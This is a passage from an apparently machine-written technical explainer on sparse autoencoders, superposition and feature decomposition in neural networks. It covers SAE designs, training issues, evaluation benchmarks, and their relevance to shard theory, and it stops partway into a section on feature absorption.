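# Sparse dictionaries and feature decomposition as tools for finding separable components in neural networks

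## Features, superposition and the idea of a shard

Feature decomposition is a family of methods for splitting a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can study and change one at a time. The most popular of these methods train a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions of which only a few combine to rebuild the network's internal state on any one input. Training gives a network abilities but doesn't explain how they work, and the units that engineers designed, such as neurons and layers, are poor places to look for an explanation, so researchers use decomposition methods to look for better units. These methods are also relevant to shard theory, which proposes that behaviour learned from reward comes from many components, each of which switches on in particular situations. Checking whether a network contains such components requires some way of finding its parts.

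### Layers, neurons and features

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of numbers called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The list a layer produces, called its activation, changes with each input. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for every token at every layer. An activation of 512 numbers is a point in 512-dimensional space.

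A neuron is one position in that list, and interpretation would be easy if each neuron stood for one thing. Some do, such as the neurons in an image classifier that detect curves, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In language models, such neurons seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a classic vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), describes attention heads, which move information between tokens, as polysemantic too, and whole layers as too coarse.

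Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input, or of the computation, that the network itself represents. No one has a definition that settles every case. A definition that counts any function of the input includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Requiring features to be understandable to people would exclude anything a protein-folding network may have learned that chemists don't know. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and conceded that this is slightly circular. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still counted the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions.

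Most methods also assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the distance along that direction gives the feature's strength. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. Some of the early evidence came from word vectors in language models. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". Another reason to expect linear features is that a neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum, so it can detect a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction.

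The weak version, that networks represent some concepts this way, has decent support, but Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version, that they represent every concept this way, is false for at least some models. In a well-known difficult case, experimenters found the days of the week laid out on a circle, in a plane that no single direction captures. Altering the activation within planes of this kind changes a model's answers on simple calendar tasks. Even this case is contested, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a circle could also arise from several correlated one-dimensional features compressed into a layer.

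### Superposition

If features have directions but do not line up with neurons, one explanation is that there are too many of them. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, an activation $h$ is a weighted sum:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in a space of $m < d$ dimensions, and $f_i$ is the feature's strength on this input. The sum is sparse, meaning nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any one input.

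At most $m$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $m$ dimensions, so some of the $d$ directions must overlap. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. In principle, the overlaps can be small, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The Welch bound says that the largest overlap among $d$ directions of unit length cannot be smaller than $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$. For 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions, or about eight directions per dimension, the bound is a cosine of about 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

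The smallest worked example in the survey has two features and one dimension. Let $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. $h$ is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. A decoder built from ReLUs gets every case right except the one where both features are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability $p^2$. If each feature is present in one in a hundred inputs, this decoder recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each. A linear decoder recovers at most 50 per cent, however rare the features are. This kind of superposition is therefore useful only when features are rare and decoded nonlinearly.

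Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to test whether this arrangement appears without being built in. They gave the network two dimensions to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

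That settles the question for toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem, because rotation can also produce them. If two features lie exactly along two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions are still at right angles. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotation or other causes.

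The survey describes more direct evidence from Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who experimented on the Pythia family of language models. They found neurons in early layers that fire on both a particular compound word and unrelated word sequences. For one compound, adding the activations of three such neurons identified it almost perfectly, because the neurons' other triggers did not coincide. We would expect this pattern if features were in superposition. But the experiment did not count features, so it could not show that they outnumber the neurons.

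### From vision to language models

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, then finding those directions is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning, which came to neural networks from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) tried to explain why simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to small patches of the visual field at particular orientations. They looked for a set of elements that could describe natural images with only a few elements active at a time, and the elements they found resembled the cells' preferred patterns. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) extended this to dictionaries with more elements than the input has dimensions, as superposition requires. Older tools such as principal component analysis can't find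 such dictionaries because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

Arora and colleagues (2018) applied the method to language. They treated the vector of an ambiguous word as a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, and recovered the senses by sparse coding. Yun and colleagues (2021) applied dictionary learning to all the layers of a language model at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explicitly connected dictionary learning to superposition and learned the superposed directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active units. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues did the same in *Towards Monosemanticity* for a one-layer transformer, the simplest form of the architecture behind today's language models. Anthropic's summary of that work reports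 that the method decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units.

Anthropic calls the units of a sparse dictionary features. Many researchers now use the more cautious word latents, because a latent is an estimate of a feature and can be a bad one. A dictionary for images only has to describe the images economically, but a dictionary for activations is also supposed to find directions that the network uses. Accurate reconstruction does not establish that it has found them.

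### Readable features, mechanisms and separable components

People who say they have "found" something inside a network may mean one of several things. The weakest claim is that they have found a readable feature, a property that one can predict from the activations. Researchers usually check for one with a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input.

A mechanism is the computation by which weights and nonlinearities turn some activations into others. Sparse dictionaries decompose the inputs and outputs of this computation, so they do not find mechanisms directly. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the method's main limitations, since activations "are not the mechanisms themselves". A latent that fires on French text shows that information about French is present at that layer, but not how earlier layers computed it or what later layers do with it.

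A component is separable if removing or altering it greatly affects its own function and has little effect on anything else. An engineer who wants to remove one behaviour needs such a component, but a readable component is not necessarily separable. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in the middle layers of Pythia models that detect French text. Ablating (silencing) one such neuron in a model with 70 million parameters raised the loss, the prediction error that training reduces, by 8 per cent. The increase was only 0.2 per cent in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, presumably because other parts of the network carry the same information.

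Separability can also fail because an intervention removes too much. In the one-dimensional code $h = f_1 - f_2$, a decoder can read both features almost perfectly when they are rare. But deleting the first feature's direction also deletes the second feature, because the space has only one direction. Zeroing $h$ only when it is positive would work much better. Separability therefore depends on the intervention as well as on how the network stores features.

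Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale of six levels. Showing that a decoder can recover a feature's value puts a claim near the bottom. Higher levels require showing that a method has found the feature's actual direction, or that the network still behaves normally when a reconstruction replaces the activation. Evidence that intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route ranks above these. The top level, where claims to have explained a mechanism belong, requires an account that predicts internal and behavioural results that nobody used in fitting it. The scale has no separate level for separability, and an intervention can change behaviour by the claimed route while also disturbing many other behaviours.

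### Shard theory

Shard theory is about how reward shapes what a learner pursues. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 as a theory of human values, and CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, summarises it in a notice titled *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time, the person develops a lasting pull towards friendship that is active in relevant situations. Pope and Turner define a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". "Downstream" here means that those events produced the computations.

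Their fullest example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. The baby happens to take a sip, the taste of sugar triggers a reward, and the reward strengthens the computations that led to the sip. At first these are little more than reflexes, such as reaching for juice when it is in front of the baby. Once the baby has some model of the room, it can learn to turn round for juice it cannot see, because turning round has previously let it reach the juice and taste sugar. After many episodes the baby has a "juice-shard", a bundle of such influences that all steer it towards juice. On this account the baby ends up wanting juice, as an object in its model of the world, and need not want the reward signal that trained it. LawrenceC's *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), which restates and criticises the theory, counts this among its central claims.

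Context is one of three parts of the definition that matter for finding a shard. A shard is inactive much of the time, and Pope and Turner expect it to be strongest in situations like those in which reward shaped it. They use this to explain why most people would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, while few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. On their account, the rewards that built up people's concern for children mostly came face to face.

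Shards also steer behaviour. Pope and Turner speak of shards "bidding" for plans, a metaphor for raising the probability of some plans over others. LawrenceC explains that a shard need not plan, which distinguishes shard theory from accounts that divide a mind into several small rational agents.

Shard theory holds that shards originate in reinforcement. Udell and Noosphere89 write in the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the theory that, in both biological and artificial networks, reward strengthens the circuits that implement a shard, and the shard then becomes more likely to trigger on similar inputs.

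None of this specifies what a shard looks like in weights or activations. It might be a direction, a group of weights, a circuit running through many layers, or a pattern spread so thinly that no method would isolate it. LawrenceC found neither a precise definition nor a procedure for identifying shards in a given agent, and doubted that shards were the right level of analysis. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), a sympathetic essay, expresses the same puzzlement about what it would mean for shards to compete or form coalitions inside a network. The wording has hardly changed since, and the *Shard Theory* wiki entry, last edited in January 2026, still uses the phrase "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations". *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* tries to turn the definition into something a programmer could run, but it first has to choose what counts as a contextually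 activated computation and when two reinforcement events are similar, and it acknowledges that these choices are somewhat arbitrary.

A test for shards therefore needs a decomposition method to identify candidate parts, which can then be tested for whether they depend on context, steer behaviour and exist because of reward. The kind of part also matters, because Pope and Turner define shards as computations, which are closer to mechanisms than to readable features. Their definition doesn't guarantee that removing one shard would leave the others intact. A latent that fires whenever juice is in view would show that a network represents juice, as any network that has to deal with juice probably should, but it would not show that anything in the network pushes towards the juice.

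## Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually look for candidate parts by training a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, on a network's activations. The SAE's encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Each position in the list is a latent, and each latent has one direction in the dictionary. Researchers don't have to say in advance what the latents should stand for, which makes the method attractive in a search for shards, since nobody knows what a shard would look like inside a network.

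### Choosing the model, the layer and the text

An SAE trains on the activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. The researcher first chooses where in the network to collect those activations. In a transformer, each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read. An SAE can take its input from any of these three places.

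Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from the MLP of their one-layer model. For deeper models, researchers more often use the residual stream. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took residual stream activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so working with it takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold the more abstract features. They also hoped to reduce the problem of features that are spread over several layers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took activations from five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4, where they expected to find many features before the model narrows to predicting the next token. They gave the model only 64 tokens at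 a time, and conceded that this may be too little text to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

The choice of text matters because nothing in training pushes an SAE to learn a latent for something that never appears in its training data. Most projects use text similar to the model's own training data. For *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also used conversations with the chat models. They took users' prompts from public collections, had the chat models answer them, and continued training their SAEs on the results. Anyone looking for shards would need to take similar care, because a component that is active only in certain situations will be missing from the dictionary if the text never includes those situations. Rare situations are also a problem, since Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts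 systematically require larger dictionaries to get a latent.

The researcher then runs the text through the model and records one activation per token. Activations can differ in size by orders of magnitude between layers, so McDougall and colleagues rescale them to a standard average size so that the same training settings work for every layer. Some activations are also enormous, especially at the first token of a text. The Qwen Team leaves these out in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, because they destabilise training.

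Before training, researchers also choose the number of latents and L0, the number of latents that should be active on one input. The number of latents is often 8 to 64 times the number of dimensions in the activation, and L0 is usually between 20 and 200.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation of $n$ numbers and let the SAE have $M$ latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The original form of the SAE computes

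$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes a score for each latent, a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ plus a constant bias, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero to give the latent values $z$. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by its dictionary direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each latent therefore has two vectors, an encoder vector for detecting the feature and a decoder vector for reconstructing it, and training can make them differ.

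Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i$$

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. This term alone would not produce anything interesting, because an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions could copy its input perfectly by reproducing the neurons, using one latent for the positive half of each axis and another for the negative half.

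The second term, the L1 penalty, adds the sum of the latents' values to the loss, scaled by the coefficient $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too low, many latents are active at once; if it is too high, the SAE minimises its loss by reconstructing almost nothing. Penalising L0, the number of active latents, would be more direct, but gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and lowering a latent's value from 0.50 to 0.49 reduces the sum without changing the count.

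Training can lower the sparsity penalty without making the latents sparser, because halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every dictionary direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Some researchers prevent this by resetting every direction to length 1 after each training step, while Templeton and colleagues multiplied each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its direction.

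The training is ordinary and, at modest sizes, takes little compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor.

### Three features in a plane

A small example shows what an encoder of this kind can and can't do. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features, whose directions have length 1 and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

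$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of them is $-\tfrac12$. Suppose also that the SAE already has the right dictionary, that its encoder uses the same three vectors as its decoder (tied weights), and that it has no biases. Each latent's value is then $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i \cdot x)$.

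If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation is $x = d_1$. The three scores are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero, leaving $z = (1, 0, 0)$, and the reconstruction is exact. The overlap between the directions causes no error here because it is negative.

Now let the first two features both be active at strength 1, so that $x = d_1 + d_2$. The first two latents each score $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, and the third scores $-1$, so $z = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. The correct latents are active, but at half the true strength, so the reconstruction $\tfrac12(d_1 + d_2)$ has the right direction but half the right length. If all three features are active at equal strength, their directions cancel to zero, and no method could distinguish this activation from one with no active features.

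Better encoder weights would not fix the halving. For the first latent's activation to be 1 both when its feature is active alone and when the second feature is also active, its encoder vector would have to be perpendicular to $d_2$. By the same reasoning, it would have to be perpendicular to $d_3$. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a latent with a zero encoder vector has the same activation on every input.

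Searching for the smallest set of non-negative strengths that rebuilds $x$ exactly is slower but gives the right answer, which is $(1, 1, 0)$ for $x = d_1 + d_2$. Bricken and colleagues considered such methods but deliberately chose the weaker encoder. The exact search is computationally intractable in general, so the network under study can't be doing it, and a powerful search might find features that the network can't read. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, does roughly what an MLP layer can do. The argument is sensible, but Shi and colleagues note that a later paper repeated it but left it to be tested empirically.

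### Shrinkage, and other ways to choose which latents fire

The halving above comes from overlap between features. The L1 penalty causes a separate error called shrinkage, which appears even when only one feature is active. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ and the SAE has the right direction for it. The loss as a function of the latent's value is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at

$$z = a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

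If $\lambda$ is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 or less comes out as 0. The penalty is meant to limit how many latents fire, but it also makes the activations of those that do fire too low.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by freezing a trained dictionary, keeping the same latents active on each input, and searching for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with ReLU and L1, these values were higher on average than the originals, consistent with the penalty having held them down. Using the corrected values closed only part of the gap to newer designs. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result for the Gated SAE, a 2024 design that computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. Removing shrinkage accounted for a small part of its advantage, and most of the rest came from better directions.

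**TopK** doesn't use the penalty. The encoder computes all the scores, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero, and the loss is just the squared error. The researcher chooses L0 directly instead of trying values of $\lambda$ until the count comes out right. For this reason, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends TopK when computing power is limited. In Gao and colleagues' tests, TopK also reconstructed activations better than ReLU with L1 at the same sparsity, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. It would not help with the three features in a plane, though, because with $k = 2$ it would leave the two scores of one half unchanged.

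Increasing $k$ can make rare latents less consistent across paraphrases. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For latents active between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time, the probability fell from 0.645 at $k = 32$ to 0.497 at $k = 128$. Changing the number of latents made little difference. A larger $k$ puts the cutoff where many latents have nearly equal scores, so a small change in wording can push one of them below it. A candidate for a shard that disappears when someone rephrases the prompt would be hard to study, and the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem, because reconstruction improved over the same range of $k$.

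**BatchTopK** lets the number of latents vary from token to token. It pools the scores from a batch of $B$ tokens and keeps the $kB$ largest. Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch has two tokens, one with highest scores of 9, 8 and 7 and the other with 5, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK would keep 9, 8, 5 and 0.5, while BatchTopK keeps 9, 8, 7 and 5, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports better reconstruction than TopK at the same average sparsity. But a token's latents should not depend on which other tokens are in the batch, so researchers switch to a fixed threshold after training. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, estimates the threshold from the scores kept during training.

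**JumpReLU** learns a separate threshold for each latent. It sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.2 becomes 0 and a score of 0.7 stays 0.7. An ordinary ReLU could remove the same weak scores by subtracting 0.3 from every score, but that would also reduce 0.7 to 0.4. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalised L0 directly, which avoids shrinkage. Because L0 has no useful slope for training, they used an approximate slope near the threshold, a technique called a straight-through estimator. This method has more settings to tune.

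With JumpReLU, researchers can also shape how often latents fire. McDougall and colleagues penalised the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, and added a penalty on latents that fire very often. An aggressive version of the second penalty removed every latent active more than 10 per cent of the time. They report that latents which fire less often tend to be easier to interpret. However, the network may have features that are active that often, and this penalty would force the SAE to represent them some other way.

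**Matryoshka** SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, change what the dictionary has to achieve. The researcher picks several sizes $m$, such as the first thousand latents, the first ten thousand and the full set, and requires each of these to reconstruct the activation by itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. The early latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, which pushes them towards general features and leaves the details to the rest. The main purpose is to reduce absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one that should also fire. Shi and colleagues report that on one test with Gemma 2 2B, the absorption score fell from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance dropped by two percentage points. They also point out that the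 hierarchy is the researcher's assumption, and that the design did no better than others on models of board games, where the true features are known.

All these designs aim to reconstruct the activation, and squared error gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, some of which the network may hardly use. End-to-end training instead puts the reconstruction back into the model and penalises changes in the model's predictions. In a case Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction that barely affected the output, while an SAE trained partly on later layers' activations and the model's predictions had two. However, an SAE trained on predictions alone can preserve the output while changing how the model computes it, so its latents may describe something the original network doesn't do.

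### Dead latents

Some latents stop firing during training and never start again. With ReLU, a latent whose score is negative on every input contributes nothing to the reconstruction, even after a small change to its weights, so gradient descent does not adjust it. Barez and colleagues list several causes: unlucky initialization, a sparsity penalty that is too strong early on, and competition from latents that have already captured the common patterns.

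Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that standard, about 2 per cent of latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35 per cent in the one of 4 million and 65 per cent in the one of 34 million, which left the largest with only about 12 million working latents. Barez and colleagues suggest a much looser cutoff, a firing rate below 0.01 per cent, but say that it should depend on the situation. Their cutoff would count a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens as dead, even though it would fire about 100 times in Templeton and colleagues' sample and might represent something real and rare.

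Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling. Every so often they looked for latents that had not fired for many steps and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues combined two other measures. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder, so that each latent initially detected the direction it wrote, and they gave dead latents a job of their own through an auxiliary loss. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) gives this loss, for one activation, as

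$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{\text{dead}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $e$ is the part that the working latents failed to reconstruct, and $z_{\text{dead}}$ contains the highest scores among the dead latents. The dead latents train to reconstruct $e$, and one that learns a useful direction can start firing normally. The auxiliary loss has a small weight, 1/32 in *Qwen-Scope*, so that it doesn't disturb the main objective.

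Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents died without any countermeasures. With both measures, only 7 per cent were dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents. The Qwen Team also used the auxiliary loss and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all its SAEs, so the problem now looks largely solved for dictionaries of ordinary size.

### How large the dictionaries have become

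The SAEs of 2023 had between 512 and 131,072 latents and described a single small layer. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model until mid-2024, when Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and Gao and colleagues trained them for GPT-4. The dictionaries for Claude used fewer than 300 latents per token on average and captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Many of their latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images even though the SAEs were trained only on text.

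Both teams found that the training loss falls roughly as a power law as computing power grows, which let them use small runs to choose settings for large ones. On GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows as about the 0.65 power of the number of latents, so ten times as many latents would need about 4.5 times as many tokens. Each token would also take ten times as much computation, so the total computation would be about 45 times as large. Larger models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy. Gao and colleagues' fits improved when they included an error term that scaling doesn't remove, which suggests that activations contain some structure, or noise, that sparse sums of directions don't capture.

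Work since then has mostly extended coverage to more layers and kinds of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) includes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token.

| Dictionaries | Model | Layers | Latents in each dictionary | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
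| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | ReLU with L1 |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 | One, five-sixths of the way through | Up to 16 million | TopK |
| McDougall and colleagues, December 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes | All | 16,000 and 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers per model | JumpReLU, Matryoshka |
| *Qwen-Scope*, May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK |

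Smaller releases keep appearing. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has an SAE of 40,960 latents for each of that model's 64 layers, each trained on only 110 million tokens of programming text. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, however, the Google DeepMind team says it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, and McDougall and colleagues are more interested in using the dictionaries than in designing new ones.

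Researchers choose the number of latents, so it is weak evidence of how many features a model has. Shi and colleagues quote a warning from the first Gemma Scope release that many of its latents probably overlap, and that having 30 million latents would not prove there are 30 million features.

### Labelling the latents

The latents in a trained SAE are numbered but not named. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues found one latent that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another that fires on discussions of neuroscience. They checked such labels by having Claude 3 Opus rate, for many activations, how well the description fitted the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

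A researcher who already has a behaviour in mind can often find the relevant latents faster by starting from examples. The researcher runs the SAE on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that don't, then looks for the latents whose average values differ most. The Qwen Team describes this method alongside automatic labelling. It suits a search for shards better than automatic labelling does, because the researcher can choose examples in which a model acts on a tendency rather than reads about one. But the two sets of texts must be closely matched, or the latents that stand out may reflect some other difference between them.

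Labels can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An automatic scoring method gave a high score to an explanation covering every use of "stop", which predicted all the real activations but also many false ones. A latent's strongest examples can also be misleading, since its weaker activations may have nothing to do with the label. Gao and colleagues looked at random activations and judged that a large fraction, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

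### The usual scores

Two of the standard scores concern the trade-off built into the loss. L0, averaged over many tokens, measures sparsity. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. In the three-feature example, suppose the three single features and the three pairs are equally common. L0 then averages 1.5. The squared error is 0 for a single feature and 0.25 for a pair, so it averages 0.125. Since the variance is 1, explained variance is 87.5 per cent. That looks good, but on half the inputs the autoencoder gives every active feature half its true strength.

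Loss recovered measures how well the model still works when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activation. The score is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12, an SAE that raises it to 2.2 scores 98 per cent, even though a rise of 0.2 can be a serious loss of ability. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2 per cent on GPT-4. They preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE's reconstruction inserted, which was 10 per cent of what GPT-4 had needed. McDougall and colleagues report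 the increase in loss directly.

Automated interpretability scores test descriptions of latents. A language model writes a description of a latent, then uses it to predict which passages in a mixed set make the latent fire. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. A high score means that the latent's activity is easy to describe, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the latent.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, brought these and other tests together. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and gave each one eight scores:

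| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the reconstruction in place |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description predicts when a latent fires |
| Sparse probing | How well the latents most associated with a labelled concept, often just one, identify it |
| Absorption | How often a general latent fails to fire because more specific ones have taken over |
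| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and leave others, such as its language, alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents lowers accuracy on selected biology questions but not on other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from using an unwanted cue, such as gender when it should identify a profession |
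| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one concept harms the classifier for that concept and spares the others |

The SAEBench results show that good reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably predict how well an SAE does on other measures. Gao and colleagues had found TopK the best at reconstruction for a given sparsity, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found JumpReLU better. In SAEBench, BatchTopK led when L0 was below 100, and most designs were about equal between 100 and 500. Matryoshka SAEs were worse than TopK and BatchTopK at reconstruction, yet did best on five of the eight scores at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries generally gave better reconstructions and more interpretable latents, but most designs became worse at separating concepts as they grew. Matryoshka was the exception, at least on Gemma 2 2B, but its advantage at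 removing spurious correlations did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. Korznikov and colleagues have since found that SAEs with some weights frozen at random values come close to fully trained ones on several standard metrics.

The last four scores in the table come closest to testing for separable components, although the two that delete latents measure the effect on classifiers without running the language model. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all eight scores. However, RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation gave their best results at an L0 above 400, while a lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to understand. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a very sparse SAE has to represent several concepts with each active latent. If so, the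 best dictionary for removing components cleanly may not be the easiest to interpret.

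## How sparse dictionaries split, merge and miss features

The loss that trains a sparse autoencoder measures only how accurately and how sparsely it reconstructs activations. So a dictionary that misdescribes a network's features can have a lower loss than one that describes them correctly, and training then moves towards the wrong one. The resulting errors are systematic, and some look a lot like the components that researchers searching for shards hope to find.

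### Absorption

Suppose a network stores two features along perpendicular unit vectors, $p$ and $c$. The parent $p$ could be "the word starts with S" and the child $c$ "the word is 'short'", so $c$ is present only when $p$ is. If each feature has strength 1 when present, the activation is always $0$, $p$ or $p + c$.

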